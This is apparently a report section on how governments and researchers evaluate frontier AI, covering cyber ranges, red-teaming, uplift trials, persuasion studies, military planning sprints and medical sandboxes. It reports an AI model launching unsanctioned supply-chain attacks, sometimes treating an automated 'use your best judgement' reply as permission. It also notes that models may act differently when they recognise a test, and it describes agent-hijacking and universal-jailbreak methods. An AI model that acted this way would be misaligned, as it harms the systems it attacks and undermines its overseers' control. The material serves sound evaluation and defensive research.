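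Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. Staff took the ten scenarios most likely to produce an attack and added a line telling the model that anything not listed was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%). If staff chose the scenarios using those same 50 runs, luck would account for some of the drop, since a few unlucky runs can move a scenario up the ranking. Luck alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. But the instruction did not eliminate attacks, and with only 49 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 18%.

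*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra requested permission for a specific action at least once in 82% of runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra could only get an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that no person had written the message.

The meaning of the 29.2% depends partly on that automatic message. A person would presumably have refused some of the requests, and the attacks might have stopped there. But people increasingly leave agents to work alone, where an automatic reply may be all they get. GPT-6 Astra also frequently attacked without asking anyone. An agency planning to use such an agent would benefit from having a person answer its requests, but could not rely on the agent to make them.

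The 29.2% rate comes from scenarios that the institute wrote to give the model an incentive to attack. Most office work contains no such incentive, so the rate does not predict how often the model will attack something in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more informative than the rate, because GPT-6 Astra and Sol faced similar situations and Astra attacked more than four times as often.

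### Where simulations mislead

The biggest gap in realism on AISI's ranges is that they have no active defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the research organisation RAND, argues that testers should go beyond passive targets and include environments with active defenders. Results from Irregular, a private evaluator, suggest that adding defenders could change the results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% both on individual network-attack challenges and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%. On evading detection, it scored 52% against Sol's 51%. Success on Zero Energy depended mostly on the skills that had improved and little on evading detection.

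Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may still be consistent with its perfect record on Zero Energy, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and the institute's network had the configuration error, a missing protection and slightly old software. If the next version of the range corrects these weaknesses and the models still get through, it will be much harder to argue that they depend on weak defences.

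Zero Energy also lacks the cloud services, real users and forgotten old systems found in most companies' networks. Zorz quotes the institute as saying that a network entirely on a company's premises "is unusual today". Old systems and careless users would give an attacker more openings, so some real networks could well be easier to break into than the simulated one. Results from virtual and real tests can differ in other fields too, as the trials of medical devices in the UK's AI Airlock illustrate.

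A range also loses its value quickly. Once every strong model solves it, the success rate no longer separates them. In its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI predicted that ranges without defences would stop being hard enough to tell the best models apart. Zero Energy was meant to last longer, but its results jumped from a model that always failed to two that always succeeded.

Rapid progress makes this difficult to avoid. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. At that rate, the length more than doubles in the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

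Testers can still learn from a test that has become too easy by comparing how much time and money models need to pass it. Two models succeeded on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra needed well under half as much of either as the other model. Testers can also make a test artificially harder. For its set of shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens each, because without a limit they succeed too often for staff to measure a trend. AISI accepts that this understates what the models can do. The limit is useful for comparing this year's models with last year's, but not for deciding how dangerous a new model is. A facility that has to do both needs to run the test with and without the limit.

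Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. The institute calls this the main limitation of its supply-chain simulations and says it may explain some of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It is unclear which way this skews the results, since a model that recognises a simulation might attack more freely because nothing real is at stake, or more cautiously because someone is watching. In capability tests, a model cannot solve a range without the ability to do so, but it may fail because it did not try. This is another reason to trust the successes on Zero Energy more than the absence of success in other tests.

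### Keeping agents inside the test

AI agents have got out of test environments and acted on real systems, so isolating them is now part of a testing facility's job. In the tests above, AISI cut Zero Energy off from the internet and ran the supply-chain scenarios with no real targets.

Both methods make the test somewhat less realistic. An attacker normally uses the internet to look things up and download tools, so a model without it may perform worse than it would outside the test. An environment that another language model generates during the test is very safe, but inconsistencies may reveal that it is simulated. A facility could make its range more convincing by connecting it to a few real services, but it would then have to monitor each connection as a possible escape route.

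## Red-teaming by and for governments

On its cyber ranges, AISI switched off models' safeguards to measure what the models could do. Red-teamers more often leave the safeguards on and try to get past them. Government staff do some of this work, and governments also recruit outsiders, sometimes hundreds at a time.

### From threat model to retest

A red team starts with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm through the system and how. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the one Microsoft's red team uses, which covers the system, the person the testers are imitating, that person's methods, the weakness they exploit and the resulting harm. The team works backwards from the harm, which makes its findings more likely to matter in real use. For an agency's benefits assistant, testers might imitate a violent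 former partner trying to get a claimant's address. Microsoft's testers also imitate ordinary users who run into failures by accident.

The developer and the testers then agree on access. Testers with only the public product see what an outside attacker sees. Government testers often get much more, and NIST says developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company supplied versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards worked, and live scores from its filters. This access saves time, but the results may overstate what a criminal could do in the same number of hours.

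The rules of a red-teaming exercise set out what testers may attack and what counts as a success. In NIST's ARIA pilot, an application failed if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. Without the second condition, an assistant that refused every request would get a perfect score. Gray Swan, an AI security company, set aside $10,000 in prizes for people who found needless refusals during a public challenge held with AISI in 2025.

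Testers record each attempt, rate how serious each success is, and give the developer enough detail to reproduce it. At Microsoft, the red team only finds problems and the product teams fix them. After a fix, the testers retry the original attack. They also need to try variations, because a fix may block one attack and leave the underlying weakness in place.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. It means little unless the testers also report how many tries they allowed. Suppose an attack on the benefits assistant has a 1% chance of working on each try. The chance that 100 independent tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 1% and 63% for the same assistant, if the first counted each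 try as an attempt and the second counted each set of 100 tries as one.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Across five harmful tasks, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time on a single try, and the average rose to 80% when the testers made 25 tries at each. If every try had had a 57% chance, 25 tries would have made success practically certain, so some attacks must have hardly ever worked. Measuring the success rate over repeated tries is therefore safer than calculating it from the single-try average.

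The average also combined attacks of very different severity, from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI suggests looking at each task separately. An attack that steals files may deserve attention first even if it rarely works.

### Government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of red-teaming by CAISI and AISI. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate exercises.

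The first was CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its user. Early access helped CAISI staff learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report.

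This testing delayed nobody because the product was already on sale, but users were exposed to the flaws until CAISI found them. That may be acceptable when a company can repair a fault in a day, but not when the first misuse could do irreversible damage.

The second exercise tested safeguards against biological misuse alongside development. AISI began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Its testers looked for *universal jailbreaks*, methods that get past the safeguards for a whole class of forbidden requests. They attacked prototypes, then attacked again after OpenAI had strengthened those prototypes. The two teams met about once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product's engineering and configuration, correcting how it enforced its policies, and retraining some of its filters.

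According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Universal attacks still existed, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the tests, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

According to Anthropic, government testers attacked several versions of the filters the company uses to detect and block attempted jailbreaks, before and after release. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but it restructured the safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would not have stopped similar attacks. The company and the testers were in contact every day during critical phases.

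Both accounts come from the companies being tested, which chose what to publish. In NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), CAISI confirms that its work led to concrete security improvements, and the AI Security Institute says its biosecurity work with the two companies revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. Neither company gave success rates before and after the fixes. OpenAI also had other testers, and its three campaigns on biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the governments' work.

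Measurements across models by the AI Security Institute (AISI) offer some independent evidence that safeguards have improved. AISI found that, for some kinds of malicious request, two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort needed to jailbreak them. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

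The improvement is uneven, however. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's red-team lead said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful categories. He attributed the gains to companies' investment in particular safeguards, not to models becoming more capable. If he is right, a government worried about a neglected category cannot expect the next model to fix it unless someone pays for safeguards in that category.

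Strong safeguards still fail. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This may be the same exercise that Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes, in which expert testers found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

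### Public competitions

Small expert teams can study one system closely, while a public competition brings in many more people and ideas. AISI's challenge with Gray Swan ran for a month in March and April 2025. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts to elicit 44 kinds of harmful behaviour from 22 models, of which 62,000 succeeded. The success rate was about 3.4%, but that figure counts a beginner's first guess the same as an expert's best attack, so it doesn't measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed.

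CAISI and AISI later helped analyse another Gray Swan competition, this time on agent hijacking. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models. Participants hijacked every model at least once. Some models were much easier to hijack than others, and the more capable ones were not always more secure. An agency choosing a model for an agent therefore cannot judge the model's security by its general capability. The full paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both government institutes.

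### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's pilot tested seven applications in everyday situations. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI evaluations, ran an online round in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*).

The tasks were harmless substitutes for serious risks. Under the instructions in NIST (2025), red-teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary needs, which tested for risks from personalisation such as harmful bias, and a travel planner state falsehoods confidently. This let members of the public take part safely. It is less clear how well the results apply to the serious risks, since a developer may put far more effort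 into protecting medical records than the ending of a series.

NIST compared red-teaming with scripted prompts and with field tests, in which people used the applications normally. Annotators read the conversations, and the red-teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. It published example scores for three applications:

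| Application | Scripted prompts | Red-teaming | Field tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Red-teaming gave the worst score only for the travel planner. The scores measure the application's general validity and reliability, including whether its answers were current and relevant, and ordinary users can notice faults in these as easily as adversaries can. The meal planner's high score came from a script of only eight prompts. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the application may have struggled with scripted prompts, that users may have missed faults the annotators saw, or that the script may not have resembled real use. NIST warns against using the scores to rank the applications because they draw on only 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers and have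 no margins of error.

The pilot also showed that people can find it hard to tell whether an attack has worked. In one set of judgements, annotators found a violation 185 times and none 445 times, but could not decide 111 times. The violation rate ranges from 25% to 40%, depending on how testers count the undecided cases. Testers who publish a success rate should therefore also say who judged the attempts and how they counted the undecided ones.

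Participants in a second exercise came from the 30 best scorers. They attacked office software from four developers, in person, at a security conference in October 2024. Humane Intelligence also worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on a challenge about bias across nine countries and languages. Kennedy and colleagues, who include organisers of these events, argue that other governments could copy the approach, but they do not say how many failures the participants found. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning similar evaluations.

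### What red-teaming cannot show

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a series of failures is weaker evidence that none does. After repeated failures, the rule of three puts an upper limit on the success rate, but only for further attempts of the same kind, and attackers can change their methods. In CAISI's tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 resisted known hijacking attacks well, with the strongest working 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and AISI then designed attacks for that model, and the best of these worked 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the increase was not just due to fitting the attacks to the test tasks.

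Results also depend on how skilled the testers are and how long they have. CAISI's staff at first thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless, and would have reported them that way if they had not questioned that opinion. AISI took five hours to find a jailbreak in one model, so a team that stopped after two might have found none.

Like other test results, a red team's findings may not hold for the system's next version. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) argues that red-teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas the testers investigated, but never simply "safe". Testers who tried to fool an identity checker with forged documents, for example, would not learn whether staff trusted the checker too much.

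*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) is more critical. It found no agreement on what red-teaming should cover, how to organise it or how to judge the results, and warned that using it to answer every concern about safety "verges on security theater". This criticism applies only partly to the 2025 exercises, because they had defined targets and led to repairs. But the companies' accounts do not show how much risk remained.

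### The case for continuous testing, and its cost

MITRE wants independent red-teaming of high-risk systems before US agencies buy them and throughout their use. Continued testing makes more sense than a single test before purchase because both attacks and systems change. Anthropic says that testers who work on a system for a long time get to know it and find more complex weaknesses.

Most of the cost is skilled labour. The 5,000 hours that OpenAI reported are about three years of full-time work for one person, and they covered only biological safeguards. The developer's staff also have to prepare special versions, answer questions and make repairs. Competitions can look cheaper because their prize totals leave out staff and computing. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in the 2025 challenge, or less than $3 per successful attack, but many of those attacks probably exploited the same weaknesses.

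Automation can reduce the work that red-teaming takes. Microsoft's red team had covered more than 100 products by October 2024, and found that it could no longer do all the testing by hand. A facility could rerun its known attacks automatically after every update and save its experts for new models and major changes. In the hijacking competition, attacks that beat the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones too, but not the other way round, so a team with little time could start with the most secure model and reuse what it finds. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat the competition every quarter, which would keep the stock of attacks up to date.

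Continuous testing also requires developers to keep giving testers access. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, AISI did not receive Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. AISI could still find faults later, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone used the model.

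## Experiments with people using the system

A red team can establish that a model gives dangerous advice, but an agency needs experiments with people to learn whether a beginner could follow that advice, or whether its own staff will notice the model's mistakes. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI. But that summer, novices who could use the leading models were no more likely to finish a series of virology-related laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet.

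### People alone, AI alone and both together

The fullest design compares people working alone, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system. If participants could choose, the keenest might pick the AI, and the results of their extra effort would be mistaken for a benefit of the tool. People without the AI normally keep the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine, because the experiment is meant to measure what the AI adds to them. MITRE's instrumented rooms suit small experiments of this kind.

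An agency that compares people using an AI only with people working alone can miss that the AI does better by itself. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. The uplift over people alone was 14 points, but the AI alone was still 4 points more accurate than the two together.

A person and an AI can easily do worse together than the better of the two would alone. If an AI gets 73 of 100 cases right, and its users wrongly overrule seven of those answers and fix only three of the 27 mistakes, the team gets 69 right. *Over-reliance* is how often users accept wrong advice. If they accepted the other 24 mistakes, their over-reliance rate would be 24 out of 27, or 89%. To measure this, researchers must know the right answer to every case, which is harder for a military plan than for an arithmetic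 problem.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026) combines many experiments and finds that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a medium-sized gain. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 standard deviations. A 2024 analysis by the same researchers found a gap of 0.23, but the margins of error are too wide to show that the gap has grown.

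Results also vary greatly between experiments, partly because of differences in relative skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 analysis, combining a person with an AI helped when the person was better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. An agency therefore needs to measure its own staff on its own task. If the AI scores higher alone, the agency may still want a person involved because someone has to answer for the decision, but it should not assume that the person makes the result more accurate.

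*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also describes a mammography experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them incorrect suggestions. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. In another experiment, recruiters with a high-quality AI read CVs less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Because people can perform worse with a better model, an agency has reason to repeat its experiments with people after a major upgrade.

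### Novices in biology and hacking

Institutes that test frontier models use uplift studies to find out whether AI would help an unskilled person cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

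Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. If only 5% of the internet group had succeeded, about 20% of the AI group would have. AISI did not give the underlying success rates, which are more useful than the odds ratio to a government estimating how many people could do this.

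Writing instructions is also easier than carrying them out. AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It published no sample sizes or comparison-group results, so these findings don't yet measure uplift. More determined participants may have both used the model more and succeeded more often.

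Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published a small trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use OpenAI's o1 model. Over about three days, they tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three people with the model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

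The pilot was more useful for showing two problems with the help that a score on written questions would not have revealed. An earlier version of the model that could take video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Volunteers also said that o1's long answers slowed them down.

The largest public laboratory trial came from Active Site, a private research group, and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group could use AI, while the other had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Participants received goals but no instructions, and their tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%)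 completed the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. However, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help.

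AISI commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for hacking. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI and asked everyone to carry out three complete attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder two, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants' by five. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which may mean AI gave them the basic skills or the motivation to keep going.

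The models refused requests from half the participants with AI, and some of them had to try several more times. Unlike AISI's cyber ranges, the trial tested the models with their safeguards on, so it may understate how much the models could help someone who knows how to bypass those safeguards.

### Why small effects need large studies

Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous task without AI, and a government wants to know whether a model raises this to 10%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's *power*) and accept a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none (its *significance level*). The number of people needed in each group is then

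*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 5% and 10%, the answer is about 435 people per group, or 870 in all. If each attended as many sessions as in Hong's trial, they would spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory.

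With 77 people per group, researchers would expect about four successes at a 5% rate and eight at 10%, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer people. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% takes only 76 people per group, almost exactly the size of Hong's groups, so the trial would probably have detected a fourfold increase but could well have missed a doubling.

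Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop aiming for statistical significance in these studies. They would split the task into independent stages, let everyone attempt each stage, and record in detail where people get stuck. This is a good way to learn how a model helps, and the results could help developers decide which answers to block. It is less useful to officials who must decide whether a risk is large enough to delay a release, since three successes with the model against one without it could mean a large uplift or none. Tracking many steps, as Hong and colleagues did, gets more information from each participant, but progress on early steps may not lead to a finished product.

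Newer models can come out before a trial's results are published. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out the following February. RAND's trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and its results came out on 28 May. By then AISI had already reported that Claude Mythos Preview could complete a whole simulated attack by itself. That changed what a trial needs to test as well as the result to expect, because RAND's participants did the hacking with a model's advice, whereas a novice with a newer agent might only have to give it a goal.

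### The persuasion experiments

Larger samples are easier to recruit when the task fits into an online chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI, Oxford and other universities, compared AI with skilled human persuaders using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a randomly assigned person or AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat about a non-political topic.

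The researchers gave the human debaters many advantages. They paid them bonuses of up to £1,000, let them choose the issues, and later gave them a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in opinion, compared with the neutral chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
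| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues given 7 days ahead | 6.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with the coaching tool | 9.7 points |

The AI beat every group, by margins ranging from 8.2 points over the online workers to 4.1 over the coached debaters. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it match the debaters' message length and writing speed, which suggests that the advantage came from the volume of its arguments. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these restrictions and 12 with them.

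Many of those claims could be wrong without making the AI much less persuasive, since accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Whether participants thought the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was inaccurate. For a government, this is a form of over-reliance that testing a model's persuasive skill alone would not reveal. The models also differed widely in accuracy, so a developer could reduce the harm without making its model less persuasive.

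The last experiment measured behaviour instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The average gift was 6.6 pence higher after talking to canvassers than after a neutral chat, and 21.3 pence higher after talking to the AI. People may give away a small windfall more readily than their own money, so these figures do not predict what a real campaign would raise.

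The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on the opinions of those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A government that relied only on the first measurement would correctly conclude that AI was the stronger persuader, but would greatly overestimate the lasting effect of one conversation.

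### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has run two-week events, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), to test how AI affects military planning. Software developers watch officers work, build tools for them, and then compare the officers' results with and without the tools. The published gains in speed are very large, but the evidence on errors is mixed.

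| Event | People | AI tools | What officials said about quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025: matching weapons to targets | 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options | Accuracy similar to people's, though some options were not viable |
| DASH 3, September 2025: planning whole operations | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | 97% of the best tool's options were valid, against 48% of people's |

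The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a more flattering count for DASH 2, reporting that AI tools produced 30 times as many options as human teams. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. Seventy percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, though officials said a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

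At 70% validity, 1,800 out of 6,000 options would be wrong, and someone would still have to find them. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need almost 17 hours to check them all. A commander would do better with a few well-checked options, and speed should be measured by the time until a person can safely act on one.

In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude described how a tool might make such an error by recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. DASH 3's better score does not show that developers had solved this problem, because the simulation did not fully include weather. Henley explains in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand.

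The comparison in DASH 3 also put the human planners at a disadvantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the programme, said organisers had deliberately given officers unfamiliar problems under time pressure, with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. The developers of the best tool had reformatted the briefing material so that the tool could process all of it. The reported scores also compare the best of several tools (97%) with typical human performance (48%). Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that they had performed only one of the 13 steps in making an executable plan.

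These figures compare the AI with people, but do not show how well officers did when they used the tool that scored 97%. Officers might have caught its remaining errors, or replaced good options with worse ones. DASH 2 compared human teams with human-machine teams, but officials did not publish a separate error rate for each.

In the first DASH, officers worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new tools, according to ExecutiveGov. Any improvement could therefore have come partly from practice. The organisers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools by having half the officers use the new tools first.

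The same doubt applies to a larger event in May 2026 that combined tools from earlier sprints. An officer said that one task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that a week later they could do five or six with the tool's help. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) reports no error rates and no group that practised for a week without the tool. A later sprint measured runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures from it. The DASH series has shown that software can produce plans much faster than people, but it has not yet shown that officers who use the software make better decisions.

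### FAMOS and fading scrutiny

Officers in DASH 3 came to trust the tools more as the event went on. That is good if the tools are reliable, but people may also check less carefully as they get used to a system. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists declining vigilance after repeated accurate outputs as one way human-AI teams fail. One project in the UK medicines regulator's AI Airlock tried to detect this decline as it happened.

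FAMOS, a dashboard made by Newton's Tree, monitors the quality of the images that go into a medical AI system, changes in the AI's outputs, and how often staff agree with it. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a trial with chest X-rays at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow, with four readers at each site. The team reviewed 180 reports. Agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow. MHRA identified the rise as a pattern of over-reliance and named fatigue, time pressure, distraction and experience as contributing factors.

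The two groups of readers differed in both experience and working hours. Leeds had three radiographers with more than ten years' experience each and one trainee, all reading during normal working hours. Glasgow had four trainees, reading at irregular times, including nights and early mornings. The trial therefore cannot show whether inexperience or irregular hours mattered more. The MHRA acknowledges that, with only four readers, one person could also have produced most of the trend. The analysis was still interim, and its detailed account says only that the rise "may suggest" a susceptibility to over-reliance.

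Agreement is also an imperfect measure. If the AI reads 90% of X-rays correctly, a perfect reader will agree with it 90% of the time, and a reader who accepts everything will agree 100%. A rise in trainees' agreement from 80% to 90% could mean that they were learning from a good system. To tell learning from over-reliance, a hospital would have to check a sample of cases against a reliable diagnosis. The dashboard could help the hospital choose when to check, though the MHRA found no established method for deciding how large a change should trigger action.

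Most experiments are too short to observe such changes. The conversations Hackenburg studied lasted a median of 14 minutes, while a hospital might use a system for years. Participants may also differ from the people a government wants to learn about. Undergraduates paid to attend a laboratory are probably less determined than terrorists, and officers chosen to work beside developers may be more enthusiastic than those who receive the finished tool. An agency can reduce this problem by recruiting from the staff who will use the system, including night staff.

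Over-reliance is especially hard to measure when a system is reliable. If a system is wrong once in 100 cases, a user who reads 50 outputs has only about a 40% chance of seeing any error. Researchers can plant known errors at the start and again weeks later, and compare how many the users catch. Too many planted errors would put users on their guard, so researchers have to space them out and run the experiment for longer.

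## Trials alongside real work in the UK's AI Airlock

Hospitals can run an AI system in shadow mode to see how it performs with real patients before they rely on it. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, includes such trials in its regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock. Eleven organisations completed the Airlock's first two phases, between 2024 and 2026.

Firms in the Airlock test their own products and analyse the results, with advice from the MHRA on the plan, whereas staff at AISI and MITRE test other people's systems. During the pilot, the Airlock team did not review the firms' technical files or see their test data. The MHRA considers this appropriate because the aim was to find problems in the rules, not to decide whether a product complied with them. But it makes the results weaker evidence about the products, since each firm had an interest in doing well.

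### Selection, stages and settings

About 40 organisations applied to the pilot during two weeks in autumn 2024. Two reviewers checked each application for likely benefit to patients, novelty, a regulatory problem worth studying and readiness for a trial. They shortlisted nine and admitted five. One of the five became insolvent, so four finished. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) states that phase 2 received 51 applications, 76% of them from micro and small businesses, and selected seven.

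Pilot applicants who wanted to run virtual or real-world tests needed their own data and test environment. This requirement saved time but favoured firms already good at testing. The results may therefore be of little use for judging firms with weaker methods, whose products could be riskier.

Each project has four stages:

1. **Orientation.** The firm and MHRA staff study the product and the rules that apply to it.
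2. **Plan.** They look for gaps in those rules and write hypotheses and a test plan. In the pilot, each team collected about 30 to 40 regulatory documents and read five to ten of them closely.
3. **Test.** The firm tests the product in one or more of three settings.
4. **Review.** The firm and the MHRA turn the results into findings and recommendations.

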